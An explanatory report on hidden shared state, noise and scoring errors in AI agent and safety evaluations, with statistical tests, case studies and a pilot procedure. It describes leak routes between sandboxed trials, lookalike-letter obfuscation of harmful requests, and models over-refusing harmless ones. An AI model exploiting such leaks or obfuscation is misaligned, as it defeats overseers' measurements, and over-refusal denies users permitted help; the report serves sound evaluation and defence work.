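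Repairing a benchmark's tasks can create a new benchmark with a similar name. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had released its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. When a task's instructions and tests did not match, Z.ai changed the instructions to say what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the tests check can give away part of the answer. Scores from the two corrected versions are therefore not directly comparable.

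### User names, folder names and operating systems

Agents also read details of the machine that nobody meant to include in the task. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz describes a test of which cloud provider an agent would choose when the prompt didn't name one. The test ran under the user name `azureuser`, so "azure", the name of Microsoft's cloud service, appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, and the team couldn't tell whether it would have done so under a different user name.

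Folder names such as `poc` ("proof of concept") may have a similar effect. Mastykarz reports that agents working in such folders skipped authentication and simplified error handling, as if the code were disposable. When his team gave the same prompts to four models on Linux and Windows, several chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux.

Installed tools can also change the result. On a developer's computer, a language server checks code as the agent writes it and reports mistakes immediately. A bare test container may not have one, so the agent finds the same mistakes later or not at all. The agent software may also update itself between runs and change the hidden instructions it gives the model.

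The article relies on practitioners' reports. It doesn't give the number of runs or compare trials in which only the user name or folder differed, so it can't show how large these effects are. The mechanism is plausible because the words are in the model's input. Microsoft suggests that specific instructions in the prompt usually outweigh these words.

Microsoft recommends a neutral path such as `/workspace/project` and a container with fixed tool versions. The operating system and tools should still match those used by the people whose work the evaluation is meant to represent. A lockfile makes installation repeatable, but the evaluation then no longer tests whether the agent can choose suitable packages. Running the same tasks under two user names can reveal whether the name influences the results, which repeated runs on the same machine can't do because the name stays the same.

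## Testing a pipeline for hidden shared state

Repeating a run exposes a hidden condition only if that condition changes between repeats, so an evaluator needs several tests that each change something different. The tests below are ordered roughly by how much effort and compute they take, from checking existing logs to doing extra runs.

### Existing logs

If the harness recorded each trial's start time, trial number and worker (the machine or process that ran it), an evaluator can plot the pass rate against all three without running more trials. A drop on every worker during the same hours suggests a fault at the provider. A low rate on one worker suggests a full disk or a different software version. A rate that rises with the trial number suggests that later trials are using work left behind by earlier ones.

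These plots mislead if the harder tasks went to particular workers or ran at particular times. Assigning tasks at random prevents this. Otherwise, the evaluator can subtract each task's average over all its trials before plotting. No plot can show a condition that every trial shared, such as an answer left in every sandbox.

Detecting small time effects requires a long series of measurements. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one physics task to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but repeating daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variation in the scores. Each of the six cycles they identified had an amplitude of about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of ten answers has a standard error of about 0.08 from chance alone,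 so a plot of a few days wouldn't have shown these cycles. The study didn't measure server load, and one task is weak evidence of how much a benchmark average would move.

### Planted markers

Evaluators can plant a marker to test whether information can pass from one trial to another, which takes few or no model calls. They write a new random string in one trial and search for it from a second, both while the first is still running and after the reset. Temporary folders, the database, agent memory, the package store and the grading folder each need a different string, so that if one turns up, the evaluator knows which place it came through.

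Two controls make the result trustworthy. The first trial must be able to read back its own marker; if it can't, the write may have failed. A search for the marker string before it is planted must also find nothing, because otherwise a later match may have come from somewhere else.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, used both controls on public evaluation software. In mini-SWE-agent, a small harness for coding agents, two containers joined the same default network. The researchers started a service in one container and read three markers from the other, using only the harness's ordinary command tool. Turning off the second container's network blocked the transfer. The Harbor harness gave each project a separate network, and the same kind of read failed. Because the researchers supplied the first container's address, the test shows that a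 route exists but not how often agents would find it.

They also found a leak in the grading software for SWE-bench Pro. Two attempts at a task had separate result files but shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite the other's files. Markers placed only in the agents' sandboxes would not have revealed this leak.

LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a similar test for memory and files. For memory, one session receives a secret, and a judge checks whether the agent in the next session knows it. For files, the harness confirms from the tool log that the first session wrote a marker, then scans every tool result in the second session for it. In one of its examples, the memory check passes while the file check fails. An agent's denial that it knows a secret is weak evidence of isolation because the secret may be in its memory store without the agent retrieving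 it, so searching the store directly is safer.

Markers can't reveal shared state that carries no text, such as server load or the order of additions in a batch. Finding a marker also doesn't show that the leak changed any score.

### Replayed requests and cache states

Replaying about 100 saved requests at temperature zero is enough to find common instability, but if no result changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%. Zhu and Zhang used about this many requests in their judge replays.

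The saved requests already contain the tool results, so replaying them tests the model server without involving the sandbox, the web or the agent's memory. If replays match but full trials diverge, the cause is probably in the environment. Each request needs its own replay, because two trials can diverge early and stay different. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two trials at temperature zero that matched for 93 tokens. At the next token, the model wrote in one trial that it would "search for" a piece of code and in the other that it would "check" the source. In the first trial it then looked in a single file and failed the task, while in the second it searched the whole directory and passed.

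An evaluator comparing two installations should first check that both send the same tokens. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a local setup labelled tool results differently from the official scorer because of the name under which it served the model. The local setup solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks, and the official one solved 4 and 4. The problem was not apparent from these scores and was found only by comparing the prompts.

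Evaluators can use the same saved requests to test the caches with Patodiya's method, which compares repeated passes with an empty cache and a full one. This covers only the caches that evaluators can empty, and on a hosted endpoint they may not be able to empty any.

### Two runs of an unchanged system

Running the whole evaluation twice, unchanged, tests every part of the pipeline at once, but it doesn't show which part caused a difference. Comparing the two runs task by task is most useful.

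Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks in the first run and 284 in the second. Between the runs, 34 tasks go from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. The other 448 don't help to show which run went better. If only chance separates the runs, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so about 26 should go in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(34 − 18)² / (34 + 18) = 256 / 52 = 4.92.

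Chance alone would give a value at least this large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend subtracting one from the difference before squaring it, which gives 4.33 and a p-value of about 0.04. The exact calculation that Wu and colleagues use also gives about 0.04.

If the system hasn't changed, this result suggests that some condition made the second run worse. The test assumes that tasks flip independently, so a single broken worker could produce the whole imbalance. That imbalance would be poor evidence that the model had declined, but the test is meant to find problems like the broken worker. A comparison between two different models would also need interleaved trials.

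If 26 tasks flip in each direction, the score is 60% both times and the McNemar statistic is zero, yet the results of 10.4% of the tasks have changed. Old patches might have helped 26 tasks while damaged sandboxes hurt another 26. The flips might also be due to chance. A task with pass probability p gives different results in two independent trials with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 0.5. If 104 tasks have a 50% chance of passing and the other 396 always give the same result, chance alone produces 52 flips on average.

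An evaluator therefore needs several trials per task to know how many flips to expect. When *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reran an unchanged agent on 128 tasks, the score moved by 1.17 points. Over eight trials each, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so all the variation came from the remaining 35. Too few flips are also suspicious. If a model runs at a high temperature and nothing flips, the harness may be returning stored answers.

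### Changing the order, isolation and load

Shuffling the tasks can reveal state that builds up during a run or passes from one task to another. If the evaluator must run a second pass anyway, reversing the order requires no extra runs and tests every pair of tasks in both orders. Tasks that run early in one pass run late in the other, so a lower pass rate in late positions across both passes can't be due to harder tasks. However, with only two passes, the evaluator can't distinguish an order effect from a change between days, and should repeat both orders if the results differ. The test can't detect state that was present before the first task. It also works poorly when many trials run at once, because their actual order depends on how quickly each one finishes.

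Rerunning each task alone on a fresh machine tests whether other tasks affected its result. A task harmed by leftover state fails in the full run but passes alone, while a task that relied on leftover state passes in the full run but fails alone. Rerunning only the failures is misleading because some will pass the second time by chance. If a task has the same probability p of passing in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of a fail followed by a pass is (1 − p)p, the same as the chance of a pass followed by a fail. The evaluator should therefore rerun successes as well and apply McNemar's test to the tasks whose results changed.

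The evaluator can rerun just a sample of the tasks alone, as long as it includes the same share of the passes as of the failures. For a run with 300 passes and 200 failures, that could be 60 passes and 40 failures. If 15 failures become passes and only 4 passes become failures, the full run probably made tasks harder. The evaluator can't tell from this test whether the cause was damage left by earlier trials or overload from simultaneous ones, since running a task alone removes both.

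Changing the number of simultaneous trials separates those two causes. The evaluator runs the same tasks with, for example, 1, 8 and 64 trials at once, using fresh sandboxes throughout. Running short blocks at each level in random order keeps the time of day from affecting one level more than the others. A run with one trial at a time still shares a hosted endpoint with other customers.

Pass rates are a slow way to detect overload. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have an even chance of passing and the rest always give the same result. The difference between two runs has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a real drop of ten points would reach significance only about 60% of the time. Waiting times, refused requests and peak memory usually show the problem sooner, and also help calibrate machine resources.

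Detecting rare errors takes even more data. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), all runs shared one message forum. Connections to it failed 0.04% of the time with 60 agents running and 0.19% with 250. If a trial made 50 requests and failures were independent, about 2% of trials would have at least one failure at the lower load and 9% at the higher. An evaluator would need roughly 8,000 requests at each load to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

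### The design effect

When trials share a condition, the number of trials overstates how much the evaluator has learned. Suppose each trial has variance s², and any two trials in the same group have correlation r. A group might be all the trials on one worker or in one hour. The sum of m trials has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

m s² + m(m − 1) r s².

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

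(s² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 without correlation and m with perfect correlation, as when a response cache returns one answer m times. If different groups are independent, the same factor multiplies the variance of the overall score.

If 500 trials have a 60% pass rate, the simple standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. If the trials ran in ten groups of 50 with a within-group correlation of r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The standard error becomes 2.2 × √3.45, or 4.1 points, the same as for 145 independent trials. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the groups' underlying pass rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

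The next table shows what more trials would achieve if r stayed the same.

| Design | Total trials | Design effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of 50 | 500 | 3.45 | 4.1 points |
| 10 groups of 100 | 1,000 | 5.95 | 3.8 points |
| 20 groups of 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 2.9 points |
| 50 groups of 10 | 500 | 1.45 | 2.6 points |

Doubling the trials in each group barely helps because the new trials share the same condition as the old ones. The standard error can't fall below 3.5 points with ten groups, or 11 points with one, however many trials they contain. Splitting the original 500 trials into 50 groups lowers the standard error more than adding 500 trials to the existing ten groups, provided each new group gets a fresh worker or a different hour.

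To estimate r, the evaluator compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. Let B be m times the variance of the group averages, and W the average variance within a group. Then

r = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W].

Suppose the ten groups' pass rates have a standard deviation of 12.9 points, compared with the 6.9 points that chance alone would produce. Then B is 0.83, W is 0.228, and r is 0.05. This estimate is rough because there are only ten groups. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.18, so the design effect could be between about 1.7 and 10.

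This calculation first has to remove the effect of task difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the correlation between repeated trials of the same task, which is high when an agent always passes easy tasks and always fails hard ones. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the correlation was 0.304 for GPT-4o with search at the hardest level and 0.745 to 0.774 for GPT-5 with search at the two easier levels. These values don't indicate contamination, but if each worker gets different tasks, differences in difficulty can look like differences between workers. Randomly assigning tasks to workers avoids this, as does subtracting each task's average.

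Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that needs no separate estimate of r. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each trial's result, then multiplies these differences for every pair of trials within a group, counting each pair in both orders. The evaluator sums the products across groups, divides by the square of the total number of trials, and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If trials in a group tend to pass and fail together, most products are positive and the error grows.

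Miller groups related questions together. On DROP, where several questions concern one passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the unclustered 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The formula also applies to trials that shared a worker or ran in the same hour, but it's unreliable with only a handful of groups. *Contain, Conform, Compare* groups tasks by repository for the same reason. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered analysis of task-level results.

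### How much repeated agent runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, which gave 60,000 trials. The table shows the average pass rate and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
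| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 3 points about one time in six.

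Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread in any configuration, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it changes what the evaluation measures.

This variation alone isn't evidence of shared state. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a way to check. If trials are independent, the variance between run scores should equal the average within-task variance, p(1 − p), divided by the number of tasks, where p is a task's pass rate. A larger variance means tasks tended to pass or fail together. The ratio of the observed variance to the expected variance is the design effect for a whole run. To be significant at the 5% level, this ratio must exceed about 1.9 with ten runs, or about 2.4 with five.

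Bjarnason and colleagues don't report the variance within tasks, but other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, the chance of passing at least once in five trials was 52.9% on average, and the chance of passing all five was 15.5%. A beta distribution, a standard curve for rates between 0 and 1, can match the average and the five-out-of-five figure. It implies that independent trials would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, compared with the measured 1.5.

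The same method predicts 1.2 points for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, and the measured value was 1.1. For Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, a fit to the chance of passing at least once in five trials predicts 1.5 points, and the measured value was 1.7.

Chance differences between trials therefore seem to explain nearly all the variation in these three cases. At temperature zero the differences must start in the server or the environment, but their effect on the score looks much like the effect of random sampling. Ten runs are too few to rule out a shared condition that doubled the variance. They also can't reveal a bias that raised or lowered every run's score equally.

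Comparing two agents takes more runs when their scores are closer. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap with 80% probability takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. These figures assume independent runs and apply only to the same 500 tasks. Wang points out that a claim about general ability must also allow for the choice of tasks, whose effect repeated runs don't measure.

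Choosing the best of several noisy results adds another source of error. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, three changes to an agent led by 1.0 to 6.2 points in first tests. On new tasks, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed the test the project had fixed in advance. Similarly, an evaluator who runs eight independent checks for hidden state at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, so an odd pattern needs confirmation on new trials.

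### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The same request gives different text at temperature zero | Batching or a prefix cache | Replay it alone and under load, then with empty and full caches |
| Replays match, but full trials diverge | Tools, files or web pages | Find the first tool result that differs and repeat that call without a model |
| Nothing flips at a high temperature | Stored answers or grades | Turn off the response cache and repeat |
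| The pass rate changes with the trial number | Leftover files or agent memory | Plant markers, and run extra trials in fresh sandboxes at the same time |
| More failures turn into passes alone than the reverse | Damage from earlier trials, or overload | Use fresh sandboxes at the original load |
| More successes turn into failures alone than the reverse | Leftover answers, or setup work by an earlier task | Search the old sandbox, then run the suspected earlier task first |
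| Timeouts increase with the number of simultaneous trials | Quota, memory or a slow shared service | Compare waiting times and peak memory, then raise one limit at a time |
| One worker has a low pass rate | Full disk, faulty hardware or a different version | Swap its tasks with another worker's |
| All workers do worse at the same hours | Provider fault or heavy traffic | Replay fixed requests during and outside those hours |
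| The score changes over weeks | Updated web pages, packages or model | Rerun the reference solutions and the model probes |
| Saved outputs receive different grades | Judge or grading environment | Regrade them with fixed versions in a clean container |
| Flips balance and runs vary as much as expected | Ordinary chance | Run more independent trials |

### A pilot with 240 trials

An evaluator can test for most of these causes with fewer than half as many trials as one 500-task run. The sizes below are suggestions, and no study has tested the procedure as a whole.

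1. Plant markers in every place that an agent or grader can write to, and search for them from a second trial.

2. Save 100 model requests. Replay them twice on a quiet server and once under load. On an endpoint that the evaluator doesn't control, use different hours instead.

3. Choose 60 tasks from earlier results: 40 that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, ten that have always passed and ten that have always failed. The mixed tasks respond most easily to small changes. The tasks that always failed are useful because a leftover solution can make them pass.

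4. Run the 60 tasks four times. The first two runs use the normal settings on different days, the third reverses the order, and the fourth runs far fewer trials at once. Decide beforehand which results will require a follow-up.

Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours to run 40,000 trials on local models. At that rate, 240 trials would take about 21 GPU hours.

The four runs can detect only large effects on the score. If half of the 40 mixed tasks flip between two runs, a significant result needs at least 15 of those 20 flips to go in the same direction, a net change of 25 percentage points on the mixed tasks. If 27% of the full benchmark's tasks are mixed, as in *Contain, Conform, Compare*, that is about 7 points on the whole score. The markers and replays can reveal problems with much smaller effects.

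The pilot should also guide spending on the main evaluation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used a pilot of 30 multiple-choice questions to choose between adding questions, prompt wordings or repeats. The best use of the budget was more questions, followed by more wordings. Spending the same budget on asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. For a pipeline with shared state, the budget can also go to more workers and more days. If the pilot shows a clear correlation within workers or hours, more workers and days should come before more trials.

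## Refusals, rare failures and errors in safety scores

The 240-trial pilot can detect a shift of about seven points. That is useful for a coding score of 60%, but too coarse for a safety evaluation, which may need to show that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests. Safety scores often inform a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model, so a small error can change the outcome. A failed trial can also count as safe, because an empty response contains no harmful answer.

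### Errors counted as safe

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. Forty time out, and 30 of the other 960 get a harmful answer.

| Treatment of the timeouts | Calculation | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 30/1,000 | 3.0% |
| Drop them | 30/960 | 3.1% |
| Assume all would have been harmful | 70/1,000 | 7.0% |

The first two results are close, but the timeouts could still matter. If at most 5% of answers may be harmful, the model exceeds that limit when more than 20 of the 40 lost answers would have been harmful. If the timeouts struck at random, only one or two would have been harmful, but they may not be random. A refusal usually takes a sentence or two, while a harmful answer can run to pages, so a time limit is more likely to cut off the harmful answer. A limit on output length can do the same. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang,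 Xu and colleagues (2026) based their length limit on the longest replies in a pilot, because a judge would score a reply cut off midway as no answer.

Capability tests often count missing answers against the model. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs as wrong, so a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. A broken harness then produces a low score and somebody investigates, whereas it produces a good score in a safety test that counts everything except a harmful answer as safe.

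Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects they found in their own pipeline and in common methods, six of which made models look safer. In one, the software recorded "false" for something it had never measured. In another, the judge counted a reply as a refusal when the reply only repeated the request. The researchers think this is not a coincidence, because people have no reason to look for a bug when the results show that no attack worked.

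Refusals can also distort tests of dangerous capabilities. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates agents on security tasks and counts refused Cybench trials as failures. That is reasonable for someone choosing a security tool, but it would be misleading as evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns refused trials and excludes the refusals from its capability score. Only 6 of its 648 runs were refusals, so the choice made little difference.

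Sending harmless requests through the same pipeline is an easy way to check for these problems. Zhang and colleagues gave four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first as plain text and then with some letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With the altered letters, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the altered harmful requests and 30% of the altered harmless ones. A test with only altered harmful requests would rank Llama as safer than Qwen, although Llama was no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The check also catches technical faults, because an endpoint that has stopped working doesn't answer harmless requests either.

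### No failures in 300 trials

A model that gives no harmful answers in a run may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

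If the trials shared conditions, the bound is weaker. With the design effect of 3.45 from the earlier example, 300 trials carry about as much information as 300/3.45 = 87 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3.4%. This figure is approximate because a run with no failures doesn't show how failures cluster. The evaluator has to estimate the design effect from other data, and rare failures may cluster more than ordinary ones. In the worst case, the trials form six groups of 50 and all trials in a group have the same outcome, so the run amounts to six observations and the bound is 39%.

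Lost trials can matter more than either calculation. If 12 of the 300 time out and the other 288 are safe, the share of harmful answers in this run could be from zero to 4%. The evaluator can't claim a bound of 1% without finding out what happened in those 12.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sometimes find no reliable way around a model's safeguards. They then use the rule of three to report a minimum cost of finding one, at 95% confidence, rather than claim that none exists. For models whose safeguards did fail, they discount successful attempts that share components. With equal weights, this correction amounts to dividing the number of attempts by the design effect, using the average overlap between attempts in place of the correlation.

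### Refusals that change between trials

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once over all 20 trials for 18–28% of requests, depending on the model. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed among the five trials at a single temperature.

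| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes involve partial compliance. When Larsen merged that label with refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed across the 20 trials fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same label.

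The changes in the temperature-zero column can't come from sampling, but they combine server effects with noise from the judge. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5 to 17.6%. Even when the replies were identical, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen2.5 requests. At least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 changes at temperature zero therefore came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.

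*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured more directly how serving affects results. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of safety results changed, compared with 0.14% of capability results. One reviewer then read 63 candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the safety figure to about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring software had misread.

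In Kadadekar's larger comparison of 15 models, safety results changed about as often as capability results, at rates from zero to 2.39%. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. But in a third experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers. The direction evidently depends on the models and conditions, so evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

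Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases on one server. 22 labels changed with standard vLLM, and none changed with its batch-invariant mode. This is good evidence that batching caused those changes, but it is little evidence about larger models or other servers.

Other reruns at temperature zero show larger changes in single verdicts but fairly stable totals. Zhang and colleagues found that 1.0–4.3% of verdicts changed between runs, though the changes nearly cancelled out. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that accept images, reported text-only baselines of 51%, 54% and 53% for the same model in three jobs. Small changes to the request can have much larger effects. Adding a blank image raised Claude's rate from 12% to 63%, and from 10% to 64% when the researchers collected the data again. A harness that attaches an empty image to some requests could therefore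 distort results more than server noise does.

Judge noise can be large when the judge samples its verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how often attacks on safety training succeeded, first counting a success after one harmful verdict and then requiring ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, but made no difference with the judge at temperature zero, so they attribute the drop to the judge. The test set had ten prompts, so each accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate.

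They conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates, but the stricter rule, which requires ten harmful verdicts in a row, is also biased. If a judge calls a reply harmful 90% of the time, that reply has only a 35% chance of meeting the rule. A developer who used this rule would report a lower rate of harmful answers than the judge's average verdict implies. Averaging several verdicts avoids bias in either direction.

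An evaluator who controls the server can separate these causes one at a time. Regrading saved replies shows how much of the variation comes from the judge. Repeating requests at temperature zero, with batch-invariant mode on and then off, shows the effect of batching. Raising the temperature adds the effect of sampling. Separating the causes is often impossible with hosted models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, and *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer one. In such cases, outside evaluators can measure only the total variation.

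### State in the provider's safeguards

Hosted models often have filters that can block a request before the model processes it. Timm and colleagues sent 360 undisguised harmful requests ten times each to four hosted models, and found that a provider sometimes blocked a request in one trial and let it through in another. Providers blocked requests about biology most often, stopping the majority of them.

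Such variation doesn't prove that the filter remembers anything, since a filter with some randomness could behave the same way. But a safeguard could also hold state in at least three forms:

- **An account flag.** After several risky requests, the provider applies a stricter filter to everything the account sends.
- **A limit triggered by earlier requests.** After a certain number of blocks, the provider slows the account down or suspends it.
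- **A filter on whole conversations.** An early message makes the filter block a harmless later one. If the harness saves the full conversation, this is part of the recorded input. It becomes hidden shared state only if the filter's assessment carries over to the next conversation.

A safety test sends far more harmful requests than an ordinary customer does, so it could trigger an account flag or a limit. Either would make the model look safer as the run goes on, and the order of the requests would then affect the score.

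Providers document some of this filtering, such as Azure's default content filter, and some services mark a blocked reply with a `content_filter` flag, which *Beyond Success Rate* uses to count blocks. It is harder to tell from outside whether earlier requests affect later ones. Timm and colleagues' figures show that blocks vary, but not whether earlier requests influenced them. Without confirmation from the provider, an evaluator should therefore treat account flags and triggered limits as only suspected.

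The evidence that safeguards depend on how a customer reaches a model is also indirect. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put each of 141 biology prompts to 19 models five times and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code, and the researchers infer that the access path caused them, not the model's weights. However, the study's judges, not Anthropic, assigned that code, and a model trained to decline in standard words would produce the same pattern.

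A test account can face looser or stricter filters than an ordinary user's. The provider may have relaxed its filters for approved testers, which would make the product look less safe than it is for the public. A history of harmful requests might have the opposite effect. Results can also depend on how testers reach the model, since a consumer app may add its own instructions and filters that a direct connection lacks.

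An evaluator can look for these differences by repeating a small set of control requests at the start, middle and end of the run, including harmless ones on sensitive subjects. If more of them are blocked as the run goes on, the evaluator can, with the provider's agreement, send the same set from an account with no such history. Each request should be sent from both accounts at nearly the same time. Asking the provider in writing which safeguards apply to the test account also helps.

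### Separate outcome codes

The harness needs to record a separate code for each way a trial can end without a harmful answer, because the correct way to score each outcome depends on the claim being tested.

| Outcome | In a claim about the product | In a claim about the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines in its reply | Safe | Safe |
| The provider blocks the request or reply | Safe, if ordinary users have the same filter | Missing |
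| The reply is empty | Missing until someone finds the cause | Missing until someone finds the cause |
| A timeout, crash or unreadable verdict | Missing | Missing |

Empty replies need their own scoring category because they may be refusals. In *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation, an empty or null reply was the most common form of refusal by OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the smaller model failed to give a usable reply in over 90% of cases. Evaluators also need to count missing grades. An audit in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found over 100 missing files of refusal scores for each of three benchmarks, and the paper reports results that depend on refusal scores only where those scores exist.

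### Decisions near a threshold

A decision rule should use the interval around the rate, not just the rate itself, and the evaluator should write it down before the run. For a limit of 5%, a cautious rule would be:

1. The model passes if the upper 95% bound is below 5% even when every missing trial counts as harmful.
2. It fails if the lower 95% bound is above 5% even when every missing trial counts as safe.
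3. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator runs a number of extra trials fixed in advance.

In the example with 40 timeouts, the Wilson bounds are 8.4% and 2.2%, so the result is inconclusive. Wilson bounds work better near zero than the usual formula. Dropping the timeouts would give an upper bound of 4.2% and a pass. With a design effect of 3.45, that bound rises to 5.3%, so correlation between trials would prevent a pass even if the timeouts were harmless.

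The number of trials needed rises steeply near the limit. Timm and colleagues plan their tests with a standard formula, which for a limit L and a true rate p below it becomes

n = [(1.645 √(L(1 − L)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))) / (L − p)]².

This gives a model exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing and a model with rate p an 80% chance. With a 5% limit, this requires 631 independent trials if the model's true rate is 3% and 2,740 if the rate is 4%. A design effect of 3.45 raises these numbers to about 2,200 and 9,500. Adding trials until the upper bound falls below the limit is not a substitute, because each new check gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck.

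For a claim about a single dangerous request, the extra trials should repeat that request. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, based on how often the majority label in a small sample matches the majority label in the full set. But a majority is a poor standard for safety. If a model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, most of its replies are safe, yet someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

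*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead estimates a separate refusal probability for each request. It starts from a weak assumption that a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers a given request. Under that assumption, if the model refuses a request in all ten trials, the estimated chance that it will answer next time is still 4.5%.

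## What to report, and how to judge a reported score

Readers can't check a passing score near a safety limit unless the evaluator reports how many trials are missing. They also can't see most other shared conditions unless someone records them, and current rules and guidance cover only some of these conditions.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

An appendix to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as well as internal and external validity, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The requirement applies only to companies that choose to sign the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

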